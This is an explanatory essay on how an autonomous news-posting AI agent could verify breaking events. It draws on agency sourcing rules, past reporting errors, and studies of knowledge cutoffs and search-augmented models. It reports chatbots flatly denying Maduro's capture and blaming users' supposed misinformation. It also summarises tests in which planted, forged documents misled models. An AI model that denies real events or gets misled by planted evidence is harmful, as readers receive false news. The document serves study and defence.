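### Rumours and other outlets' reports

Reuters aims to report facts, not rumours, but it makes an exception for financial markets. If a rumour is moving prices, the movement is a fact and clients need to know the reason for it. In 2008 Reuters told its reporters to confirm with at least two sources what the rumour was, without spreading it, and then to find out whether it was true. The report could say that nobody was available for comment and that Reuters was still checking.

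If a market was moving too violently even for that, Reuters could publish before it knew whether the rumour was true. A second reporter then had to check the rumour while the first wrote the story. The story had to describe the rumour only vaguely, to avoid giving it credibility, and state that Reuters was urgently checking it. If the company or person concerned denied the rumour, Reuters published the denial and normally stopped mentioning the rumour. Reuters still allows for fast-moving markets, but no longer sets out these steps.

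This exception applies only when a rumour has an effect that reporters can measure and that matters to readers whether or not the rumour is true. If shares in the port's operator fell by a fifth at 14:45, an agent could report the fall and mention that traders were reacting to unverified claims about the explosion. A large number of reposts would not be enough, but thousands of people leaving the town because of the rumour would be much closer to the case Reuters had in mind.

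Agencies also repeat news from rival outlets. Reuters required its journalists to name the outlet, make every effort to check the report and tell readers if they could not confirm it. If the report was moving a market, journalists had to see it themselves before repeating it, because a trader's account of it might be wrong. The Associated Press is stricter when the other outlet relied on anonymous sources. A manager must authorise the story, and AP must try to get the information on the record, or at least confirm it through its own reporting. If any doubt remains, staff shouldn't hesitate to hold the story. At 14:40 an AP editor would have to open all three reports of a missile and check whom they quoted. If all three quoted only the anonymous post, AP would have nothing to publish about the cause.

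### Poland, November 2022

On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. AP sent an alert that blamed Russian missiles, citing a "senior U.S. intelligence official". NATO members have promised to respond to an attack on any one of them, so a false accusation was dangerous. NATO officials later concluded that Ukrainian air defences had probably fired the missiles.

Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs what happened from messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. At 1:32 p.m. US Eastern time, the reporter James LaPorta passed on the official's claim and said that Ron Nixon, an AP vice president, had vetted the source. An editor asked whether to send an alert or wait for another source. LaPorta replied that the decision was above his level, and later added that he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew. Another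 editor believed that Nixon had vetted the source and decided to publish, and the alert went out at 1:41.

Nixon had approved the source in the past but knew nothing about this tip, so AP broke its rule that a manager must vet anonymous material each time. It also published without a second source. The first version broke another rule by not explaining why the official was anonymous, according to AP's own account of the affair, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022). A later version cited "a second person", according to The Desk (2022), but did not describe this person in a way that would let readers judge what they knew. AP's exception for an authoritative figure who provides very detailed information could hardly apply to a tip with so little detail.

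Several editors saw the tip before the alert went out, and one asked the right question, but they took LaPorta's words about vetting to mean that somebody senior had checked the story. AP's standards editor, John Daniszewski, told staff afterwards that the rules can get muddled when reporters put anonymous material directly into a chat with other journalists. The 2008 Reuters practice of recording a supervisor's approval on the story itself might have exposed the mistake, since somebody would have had to name who had approved this particular claim.

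AP had also attributed the claim to an official. People at AP did not think the tip was deliberate misinformation, and it may have reflected what senior officials believed in the first minutes. So the sentence "an official says Russian missiles hit Poland" may have been true, but AP still retracted the story.

### Boston, April 2013

Two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, several news organisations reported an arrest that had not happened. AP tweeted at 1:42 p.m. on 17 April that an arrest was imminent. The Boston Globe reported an arrest ten minutes later and CNN soon followed, while NBC, CBS, NPR and Reuters reported that there had been no arrest. Boston police ended the confusion at 2:33, according to PBS's *Boston Marathon Bombing Sparks Clashing Reports Regarding Possible Arrest*. In a statement quoted in DW's *'No arrest' made in Boston* (2013), the FBI said that, "contrary to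 widespread reporting", no arrest had been made.

Associated Press' *Correction, issued April 18, 2013* (2013) shows that AP's claim that a suspect was in custody came from one anonymous law enforcement official. By January 2009, AP had already published its rule that anonymous material needs more than one source, with the exception for an authoritative figure. AP therefore either broke the rule or used the exception.

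If it used the exception, the exception was too weak. The official added that the suspect was expected in federal court, but someone who has been misled can also repeat details that make a claim sound well informed. This official had heard about the investigation in a briefing and stood by the claim even after the FBI had denied it, according to Associated Press' *FBI denies reports of Boston suspect in custody* (2013). Reuters asked that a single source have first-hand knowledge unless the source was an official spokesperson, and a confident source may not have that knowledge.

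A second source might not have prevented the error. CNN's first source was also a federal law enforcement official. Three other officials later told the network there had been a misunderstanding among officials, according to Truthdig's *Justice Department Says No Arrest Made in Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013). A reporter who called a second official in the first few minutes could have reached someone with the same wrong information. The agencies' rules need more than one source, and those sources need to be independent of each other.

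### Tucson, January 2011

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. NPR, the American public radio network, reported that she had died, but she was alive and in surgery. NPR's spokesperson told Politico, as quoted by Poynter, that the network had two sources for the report, one in the county sheriff's office and one in a congressman's office.

The report had enough sources, but the rule was too weak here because editors applied it by number alone. NPR's executive editor for news, Dick Meyer, told WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that the two were not "two appropriate sources". Neither had been in the operating room or had spoken publicly for the hospital. The day after the shooting, NPR (2011) called the report "an error of judgment in a fast-breaking situation".

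A reporter with a better source got the report stopped. Ted Robbins of NPR was at the shopping centre where the shooting had taken place when he got a call from a lawyer who was sitting with Giffords' mother outside the operating room. Robbins called the editor on duty in New York, who told him that she had two sources, who were in government offices. "That's not good enough," he replied, according to This Is Tucson, and he insisted that NPR stop the report.

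The manager of the Tucson television station KVOA admitted, in remarks quoted by Adweek, that it had reported the death after NPR, Fox News and CNN did. The station retracted the report within ten minutes. At AP, by contrast, two reporters stayed sceptical of NPR's report, and the agency later gave them a $500 prize (Poynter, 2012).

NPR's news blog carried the claim too, but attributed it to an unnamed source in the sheriff's office and kept warning that nothing was certain. NPR's ombudsman, who handles complaints from the public, thought the blogger had dealt with it "just right". In MPR News' *How NPR pronounced Gabrielle Giffords dead* (2011), another journalist asked why the blog had posted the claim at all. When a death is unconfirmed, it seems better to leave the claim out. The blog was honest about the uncertainty, but Giffords's family could still have read the post, and most readers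 would have lost nothing by waiting. An unconfirmed report of toxic smoke from a harbour fire would be different, because people nearby might need to act immediately.

### What the rules take for granted

Agency reporters can question their sources. The Associated Press has told its reporters to ask anonymous sources how they know their information is accurate. Reuters advised reporters who doubted a caller's identity to ring back through the switchboard of the caller's organisation. An agent that can only search the web can't ask the author of the 14:20 post whether she saw a missile or heard about one from a neighbour. It also lacks the source that Reuters ranked highest, a colleague at the scene. Some agents can send emails, but an official who risks her job by talking to a reporter relies on the agency's promise to protect her and has little reason to trust an unknown account.

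Reporters also risk their jobs and reputations when they publish. Reuters tells them to consider beforehand how they would withstand a challenge or a denial, and AP warns that a breach of its standards can lead to dismissal. A language model has no job or reputation to protect. Its operator may have both, but an operator who runs a dozen anonymous news accounts can abandon one after a false report and start another. Even in a newsroom, the penalty may not fall on the people who decided to publish. AP fired LaPorta, who had left the decision to his editors, and did not expect to discipline the editors who published.

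How much a second reader would help an agent that posts alone depends on what that reader knows. Robbins could stop the Giffords report because he had spoken to someone at the hospital. The editors in the Poland case read the same short message and had nothing to check it against. A second reader who sees only the agent's draft and search results would be in a similar position.

The agencies also rely on judgement. Reuters advises its journalists, "If it sounds wrong, check further." They follow the news every day, so they have a fairly good idea of what would be surprising. The agent at the harbour learned what is surprising from training text that ended a year ago.

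## Why does a model misjudge what happened after its training?

On 3 January 2026 the United States raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, after news organisations had reported the capture, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen". Perplexity's reply was that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that Claude and Google had not made the mistake.

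Wired attributed the errors to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system had failed to search on 3 January. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbot companies use an automated router to decide which questions need a search. They don't disclose how the router works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

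When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing of the error, it no longer made the mistake, and he assumed that OpenAI had stepped in. This retest doesn't prove that routing was the whole problem. The training cutoff and the missing search are compatible explanations, since the model knew nothing about the raid because of its cutoff and stayed ignorant because it didn't search. But neither explains why it denied the raid instead of saying that it didn't know.

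### How a model's knowledge ages

Researchers call the mismatch between the period a model learned from and the period it is asked about temporal misalignment. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured it by training two models on equal amounts of text. One model's training text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. Both then had to predict the words of other articles from those two years. Their scores were measured in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On the larger of two news collections, the older model scored 21.3 and the newer one 18.4, making the older model's perplexity 16% higher. The gap was wider for articles published longer after the older model's training text ended.

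The older model did worst on names and numbers, and it fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It did especially badly on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. Its perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the first was still in its context. So a model can pick up news from text it is given without retraining, which is the idea behind retrieval.

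As a model's training data gets older, its performance declines much faster on some tasks than on others. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained models on text from one period and tested them on text from another (*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, 2021). Over five years, scores fell by as much as 40 points out of 100 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, but by as little as one point for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review.

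Both teams used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 chatbot. But size alone did not solve the problem in 2021, when a model trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger that wasn't. The pattern is also a problem for an agent that covers public affairs, because it writes mostly about names, figures and politics.

*Dated Data*, the source of the tax-code example, shows why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. The study tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and used the date of the version each model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched versions from around mid-2019. New collections of web pages contain many old ones, and the software that removes duplicates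 misses copies that differ slightly. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. A model's effective cutoff therefore varies between the sources it learned from.

Standard tests can hide this ageing. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked the answer keys of five popular factual-knowledge tests against the web in July 2025. For questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers were out of date. One key still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for a current answer on 17% to 24% of these time-sensitive questions, depending on the test. The web check was about 90% accurate, so these figures are approximate. A developer who picks a model for a news agent by its score on an old test may be rewarding outdated knowledge.

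### When a missing record is evidence

Suppose that someone asks the agent whether there has been a large explosion at the harbour, and its model learned of none in training. Bayes' rule gives the effect that this should have on the agent's belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(no record, if it exploded) ÷ P(no record, if it did not)

The result of the division is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 counts against the explosion, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the belief where it was. The ratio depends on when the explosion would have happened, as these invented figures show:

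| Supposed date of the explosion | Chance of no record if it happened | Chance of no record if it did not | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before the cutoff | 2% | 100% | 0.02 | 2% |
| The last month before the cutoff | 60% | 100% | 0.6 | 38% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A large explosion ten years before the training cutoff would have left thousands of pages in the training data, so their absence is strong evidence that the explosion didn't happen. An explosion in the month before the cutoff would have left fewer pages, so their absence is weaker evidence. An explosion after the cutoff couldn't have left any, so the lack of a record shouldn't change the agent's belief about whether it happened.

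The same goes for facts that the model does remember. People writing in 2024 called Maduro the president, and they would have done so whether or not anyone captured him in 2026. Events announced in advance, which rarely include raids or explosions, are a small exception. If a model has no record of plans for an election a month after its cutoff, that is some evidence that no election was due.

An agent may still start out doubtful, because large explosions are rare. Suppose the chance of one at this harbour today is 1 in 100,000, and the port authority is a million times more likely to announce an explosion if one has happened than if none has. After the announcement, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour, or 91%. If the agent also counts its lack of any record of the explosion as evidence, using the ratio of 0.02 that suits old events, the odds drop to 0.2 to 1, or 17%, and it would dismiss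 a true announcement as probably false.

### From "no record" to "it did not happen"

A model that reasons "I have no record of it, so it did not happen" assumes that it would have a record if the event had happened. That assumption is nearly always true for major events before the training cutoff. A model is right to deny that there was a world war in 1995, and denying unrecorded events would give it the right answer to almost any question about the past. The assumption is false for events after the cutoff, but a question's wording may not show that it is about one of them.

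Once a chatbot has concluded that an event did not happen, it has to explain why the user is asking about it. According to the account that Marcus quotes, ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion over Maduro on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. This makes the error worse, since the user may have read an accurate news report. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the two chatbots went through these steps, but their answers match what such reasoning would produce.

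Developers can train a model to distinguish events it has no record of from events after its training cutoff. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) does this with invented events and a fictional cutoff of December 2035. For an invented event dated 2030 to 2035, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of it. For one dated 2036 or later, the preferred answer is that it falls after the cutoff and the model cannot answer. The training discourages replies that make up a fact about the event, and neither preferred answer denies that the event happened.

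### Supplying the date

An agent that doesn't know today's date can't tell which row of the table applies. If it thinks the supposed explosion is equally likely to have happened after its cutoff or ten years before it, its likelihood ratio is the average of 1 and 0.02, or 0.51. It would then roughly halve the odds of an explosion only because nobody had told it the date. The obvious remedy is to include the date and the model's cutoff in the instructions sent with every request.

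This works only partly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) measured in two ways which year models treat as the present. The first was to ask them directly what year it was. The second was to give them openings such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and find the year at which "was" or "were" stopped being a more likely next word than "is", "are" or "will". In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the year found by the second method was on average ten months away from the end of the training data.

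The researchers then told a small model that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. Even after they had trained the model to use such a line, it named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and kept implying a year between 2019 and 2030. The largest Qwen model they tested always named the right year, and its tenses matched in 53% of cases. Editing the model's internal values could shift either measure while leaving the other almost unchanged.

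These models were all open, with at most 27 billion parameters, and choosing between "was" and "will" is very different from judging a news report. Still, the result suggests that an agent could put the correct date on a post and then describe last spring's election as still to come.

Models also account poorly for elapsed time when they decide whether to check something again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' decisions with people's in conversations where an assistant has already looked something up and must either reuse the result or look again, given how much time has passed. Random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time. Of 18 models, the best barely passed 55% without timestamps, and none got above 65% with them. Telling the models exactly how much time had passed made little difference, and neither did a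 general reminder to be aware of it. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and further training greatly improved several small ones.

The study did not involve news, and many newer models have appeared since. But the harbour agent faces the same decision if it searches at 14:10, finds no known cause and has to write again at 15:05. If it reuses the earlier result, it misses the government's statement. A developer should therefore give the model the date but have ordinary software compare an event's date with the cutoff and discard search results after, say, ten minutes.

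### Treating memory as dated background

Another rule is to attach a date to whatever the model learned in training. The agent should read "the country is at peace" as "the country was at peace when the training data ended". Perplexity's answer about Maduro shows that adding the date is not enough. The words "as of late 2025" were accurate, as CJR points out, but the same answer flatly denied the raid. Dated information only supports claims about that date, so the agent needs a newer source before it writes about the present.

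An agent can also repeat outdated information in a post that doesn't deny any event. An agent that wrote about Venezuelan oil on 4 January and mentioned "President Maduro, who governs from Caracas" would have misinformed its readers without considering whether the raid took place. Grok made a similar mistake when it said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Before posting, an agent should check who holds any office it mentions and whether any figure it gives as current is up to date.

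What the agent learned in training is still useful. At 14:05 it may know that the harbour is beside a fuel depot, how far the harbour is from the border and what kinds of cargo can explode. This can help it decide what to search for and notice when a video shows the wrong coastline. It also knows base rates, meaning how often each kind of event happens. In a country at peace, fuel accidents at ports are far more common than missile strikes, which is a good reason to be wary of the anonymous post at 14:20.

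Some of this knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Coastlines hardly change in a year, but a country's base rate for missile strikes can change overnight if a war begins. The agent should check whether the country is at war before relying on that rate.

### Searching before denying

The most important rule is that an agent must search before it denies a recent event. Searching would very probably have worked in the Maduro case, because accurate reports were already online when Wired asked.

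A policy that requires fewer searches is to let the model decide when to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), models scored higher on questions they chose to answer from memory than on questions for which they searched, which is some evidence that they are fairly good at recognising what they already know. Another option is to search only when the model reports low confidence. According to *Look It Up* (2025), stated confidence is reasonably well calibrated when models answer from memory. But ChatGPT's denial was emphatic, so a check for low confidence would probably not have triggered a search.

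Models are also bad at estimating how soon an answer will go out of date. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. Six open models were asked to pick the class for each question. The best, Gemma 3 27B, was right 52% of the time and within one class 79% of the time. Another language model produced the labels used for scoring, and human judges agreed with 76% of those they checked, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

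The same model did much worse on questions whose answers change faster in some circumstances than in others. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions in two different contexts, and it chose the right class in both only 14.8% of the time. "Who is the president of Venezuela?" is another such question. For years it needed no search on most days, but on 3 January it did. The prompt in the experiment described the new circumstances, but in real use the model can only learn about the raid by searching. The best reason to make the search compulsory is that the model wouldn't realise the question had become urgent until it had searched.

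Compulsory searches use extra resources. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as extra searches that use resources out of proportion to the correct answers gained, and notes that the acceptable amount depends on the use. Casual conversation justifies little searching, and medical diagnosis justifies much more. An account that publishes a few dozen posts a day is closer to medical diagnosis, because each extra search uses few resources and a false denial reaches every follower. The rule also covers only denials of recent events, so the agent can still write from memory that the harbour opened in 1911.

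A search that finds nothing does not settle the matter either. At 14:01, one minute after the explosion, the agent might find no report of it because no reporter has had time to write one. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then close to 1. It falls as the hours pass, and by the next morning an empty search would be strong evidence against a huge explosion at a busy harbour. If asked at 14:01, the agent can truthfully reply "I found no reports as of 14:01", but it has no grounds to deny the explosion or to post about it unprompted.

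An agent should abstain when its search tool fails. In its tests on news from after the models' cutoffs, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) treats searching as the right action for a model with a search tool and abstaining as the right action for a model without one. An agent whose search has timed out is in the same position as a model without the tool.

Developers can write the rule into the agent's instructions, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that such instructions influence whether a model searches. But the model's own tendencies also influence this, so an instruction alone may fail. It is safer for the publishing software to hold back any denial of a recent event until the log shows a search completed in the past few minutes. The software then has to recognise denials that don't use the word "not", such as "Maduro remains president" or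 "Claims of an explosion are misinformation".

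## How much does live web search help?

Web search makes chatbots much more accurate about recent news. When Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on same-day BBC reports, they answered 89% to 97% of the American and Canadian questions correctly with search, and 51% to 61% without it. Scores are much lower on tests with harder questions. An agent that searches every time will still publish errors, because it may miss the right page, or find it and then rely on a different one.

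### From query to post

An agent that searches before posting can go wrong when it forms a query, retrieves pages, selects the ones to rely on or writes its answer.

The wording of a query can skew the search results. After reading the anonymous post about the harbour, the agent might search for "missile strike harbour deaths", and most of the results will mention a missile. A model may also put the wrong year in a query, because its training data makes an earlier year seem current.

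Retrieval can fail even when the query is sensible. The port authority's statement may be in a language the search engine covers poorly, or an old report of a fire at the same harbour may rank above it.

The model can also find the right figure and choose a wrong one. One question in the BBC test was about the television series *Heated Rivalry*, which reportedly cost less than C$5 million (US$3.6 million) an episode. Claude found several figures, including the right one, but chose C$3.6 million. It took this from a site that gave the cost as "about $3.6 million", probably in US dollars.

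Finally, a model can fill a gap in its sources with a guess. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. It estimated the time from the length of the lockdown and answered 15:30, but the BBC had reported that he heard nothing until after 17:00. If the model had posted its answer, readers could not have known it was a guess.

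### Same-day news

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected reports from the BBC's English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Gemini 3 Flash turned the reports into 2,100 questions about details such as names, dates and figures, each with five possible answers. Six chatbots answered every question on the day of the report, using their own web search.

| Chatbot | All six languages | Hindi |
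|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, but the researchers estimate this at no more than about one percentage point. The top scores are well above those on an earlier test of current-affairs questions, where the best systems reached about 60% in 2022 and the low 80s by 2024.

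These multiple-choice scores overstate how accurate an agent would be, because an agent writing a post has no list of answers to choose from. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day's questions in April, with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to produce the answer themselves. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost more than 20.

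Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English shipping sites put the figure at 10% to 12%, and a chatbot that relied on them got the question wrong. The researchers sent all their searches from the United States, which may have favoured English pages, and the Hindi questions covered more local news. An agent reporting on a harbour in India could face both problems, especially if its operator runs it from an American data centre.

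Three of the chatbots, Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site, but they usually found the same facts elsewhere. Chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate.

### Questions that contain a mistake

The chatbots did far worse when a question had a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. One question drew on a BBC report that described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered version asked who the six survivors were, and one of the wrong options accurately described the dead.

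The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service. On the altered questions they scored between 19% and 70%:

| Chatbot | Noticed the mistake | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. Grok often reached the correct answer without identifying the mistake in the question. Claude often identified the mistake but still chose a wrong answer. For an agent that posts on its own, identifying the mistake may be more useful than the final answer, because publishing software can hold back a draft with a bad premise only if the model has flagged it.

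The test was small, in English only, and designed to mislead, so the 19% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 fails in ordinary use. But an agent can introduce a false premise itself, for instance by reading the 14:20 post and then searching for the missile's death toll. The researchers describe models that accept a false premise and then search for material that fits it. A neutral query such as "harbour explosion cause" should reduce this risk, although the researchers did not test reworded queries.

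### Facts that keep changing

The BBC questions were about details that had just appeared. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied facts that change over time, so that correct and outdated versions are both online. They built a set of tests, TREK, from 144 such questions in three existing collections. One question is about who has won the most Album of the Year awards. Older pages name two people who were tied with four wins each. Newer pages report that Taylor Swift has the most wins of any artist, which is true but answers a narrower question.

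The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with search and 48.6% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 64.6%. These scores are probably a little too low, because Hu and colleagues kept the collections' original answer keys, including some they later found to be wrong. Most of the wrong ones had gone out of date.

They also ran a controlled test without live search to see what misleads a model once it has the right information. They gave each model a fixed set of documents that always included the correct evidence. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, scored 70.8% with this evidence alone. Adding up to 20 outdated documents lowered its score only to 64.6%, since a model can usually avoid being misled by old pages if it prefers the newest one.

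The hardest version mixed outdated pages, newer pages that answered a slightly different question, and planted documents. The planted documents were either old pages with new dates or copies of the correct evidence in which a language model had changed the answer. When the researchers also hid the source of every document, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell to 34.0%, less than half its score with the correct evidence alone. A separate check found no significant difference between 5 and 20 outdated documents, so the number of documents was not the cause.

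With the sources hidden, some of the questions may have become impossible to answer, because a careful person might also struggle to tell a genuine page from a good forgery. Two people checked 30 questions and could still identify the correct answer in all of them, but Hu and colleagues accept that others may have become ambiguous.

The models relied heavily on the labels attached to documents. When the researchers swapped the publication dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the source names of genuine and planted documents lowered it by 23.6 points. Trusting a known source is often sensible, and news agencies do it too, but an agent that relies on the name alone will believe a false report about the harbour if it appears on a respectable site. A hoaxer can also easily put today's date on an old story.

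### Why the two studies blame different steps

Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the chatbots' errors to retrieval, but Hu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the model reasons about what it has retrieved. Developers should improve the search engine if Suzgun and colleagues are right, but doing so will help much less if the main problem is reasoning.

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies label errors. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors in the BBC test into eight categories:

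| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was in an unusable form | 9.2% |
| The chatbot put its own reasoning above the evidence | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| It misread the correct source | 3.3% |
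| It confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The 71.5% is the sum of the first two rows. The sailors question belongs in the second row because the chatbot found a relevant page with a different figure and repeated it accurately. Suzgun and colleagues count this as a retrieval error, although they note that the model itself writes the queries and helps choose the sources.

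Hu and colleagues first checked whether the correct information was anywhere in the search results. If it was, and the model answered from another page, they recorded a reasoning error. If the information was missing, they recorded a retrieval error, added the missing page and asked the model again. A second wrong answer added a reasoning error to the same case, so a model could get a reasoning error for mishandling a page that its own search never found.

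Suppose the agent finds an early death toll for the harbour and a corrected one, and posts the early one. The BBC study could count this as a retrieval error because the agent used a related source with different details. TREK would count it as a reasoning error because the corrected toll was in the results.

The figures are closer if retrieval errors include only cases where the search clearly failed, which leaves 38.8% in the BBC study. In TREK, a bad query or a failed search contributed to 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while reasoning errors contributed to 88.9% and 100%, respectively.

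Differences between the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. A detail from one day's BBC report may appear on only a few pages, so it is hard to find but easy to read once found. A fact such as an award record appears on thousands of pages, many of them outdated, so the main difficulty is choosing between them. Nearly half of TREK's questions also came from a collection whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed to answer it correctly.

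The studies also tested different models. GPT-4o mini, by far the weakest chatbot in the BBC test, made about 650 of the test's 1,497 errors. Hu and colleagues diagnosed only the two strongest models in their comparison, which are less likely to search badly. Their paper's percentages also come from few cases, apparently 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so judging a handful of them differently would change the percentages noticeably.

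Both conclusions can therefore be right for different posts. The search is the step most likely to fail when the agent is looking for the name of a ship that only a local newspaper has published. If it is looking for the cause of a widely reported explosion, it will find plenty of pages, and the danger is that it will trust the wrong ones.

### One model, several search tools

The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. On TREK's questions, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily, a search service for AI agents, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Poor search results may have led it away from answers it would otherwise have gotten right, since most of the questions were about 2025 or earlier and its training data ran to August 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model that answered far fewer questions correctly without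 search, improved with every search tool.

In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) found similar swings on recent news. They used language models to write questions that combine facts from several articles about one event, and a person checked the 200 questions in the main test. Without search, the models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were educated guesses. For example, several models inferred from the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad that it had probably carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock.

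With search, scores ranged from 11% for a small Llama model to 90% for GPT-5.2 using OpenAI's search. GPT-5.2 scored only 74% with the researchers' own search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the researchers' tool (82%) than with Anthropic's (40%). The researchers could not see enough of the companies' systems to explain these differences. The same Claude model had scored 90.4% with Anthropic's search on the BBC questions, which were multiple-choice and usually needed only one article. A score from one test may not carry over to another tool or kind of question, so developers need to test the whole agent.

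Several searches usually worked better than one. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode answered 48.5% of questions correctly with one search allowed, 80.5% with up to three and 84.5% with up to five. Allowing seven didn't help further, and Claude's score fell from 82% to 67%. Some of the early improvement came from models that broke the rules when they had only one search, because breaking the rules counted as a failure.

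Two other problems in the logs matter for unsupervised posting. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search or browsing commands in the wrong format in 44% of cases, which is another reason for software to check the log for a completed search. Models also relied more on the short extracts in search results than on full pages, and GPT-4.1 opened an average of 0.6 pages per question. An extract might read "Missile hits harbour" and leave out the next sentence, which attributes the claim to an anonymous post, so an agent should open every page it intends to rely on.

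### When the evidence contradicts the model's memory

A search does not help if the model rejects what it finds. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to judge claims from memory and then again with a piece of evidence (*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*). Most of the models were small or are now old, so the differences between them are more informative than the exact scores.

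The researchers first gave the models false evidence against claims they had judged correctly. When DeepSeek-V3 had given the same correct verdict every time from memory, it kept that verdict in 72% of cases. Llama 3 8B kept it in only 30%. Even a knowledgeable model can be easy to mislead. Qwen3-32B had been the most accurate from memory, with 88% of its verdicts correct, but false evidence cut this to 45%.

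The opposite test gave the models correct evidence for 3,995 true claims about events after their training cutoffs. The models had judged these claims wrongly from memory. With the evidence, Llama 3 8B got only 3% of the claims wrong, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 74% wrong and Phi-4 75%. These are the same kind of error as the denials of Maduro's capture, except that here the models had been given the correct evidence.

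Every claim in this second test was true, so a model that labelled everything true would have scored 100%. Llama's high score therefore doesn't show that it can tell true claims from false ones, and its poor result with false evidence suggests that it accepts claims too readily. If it ran a news account, it would report the harbour explosion promptly and then probably repeat the missile rumour.

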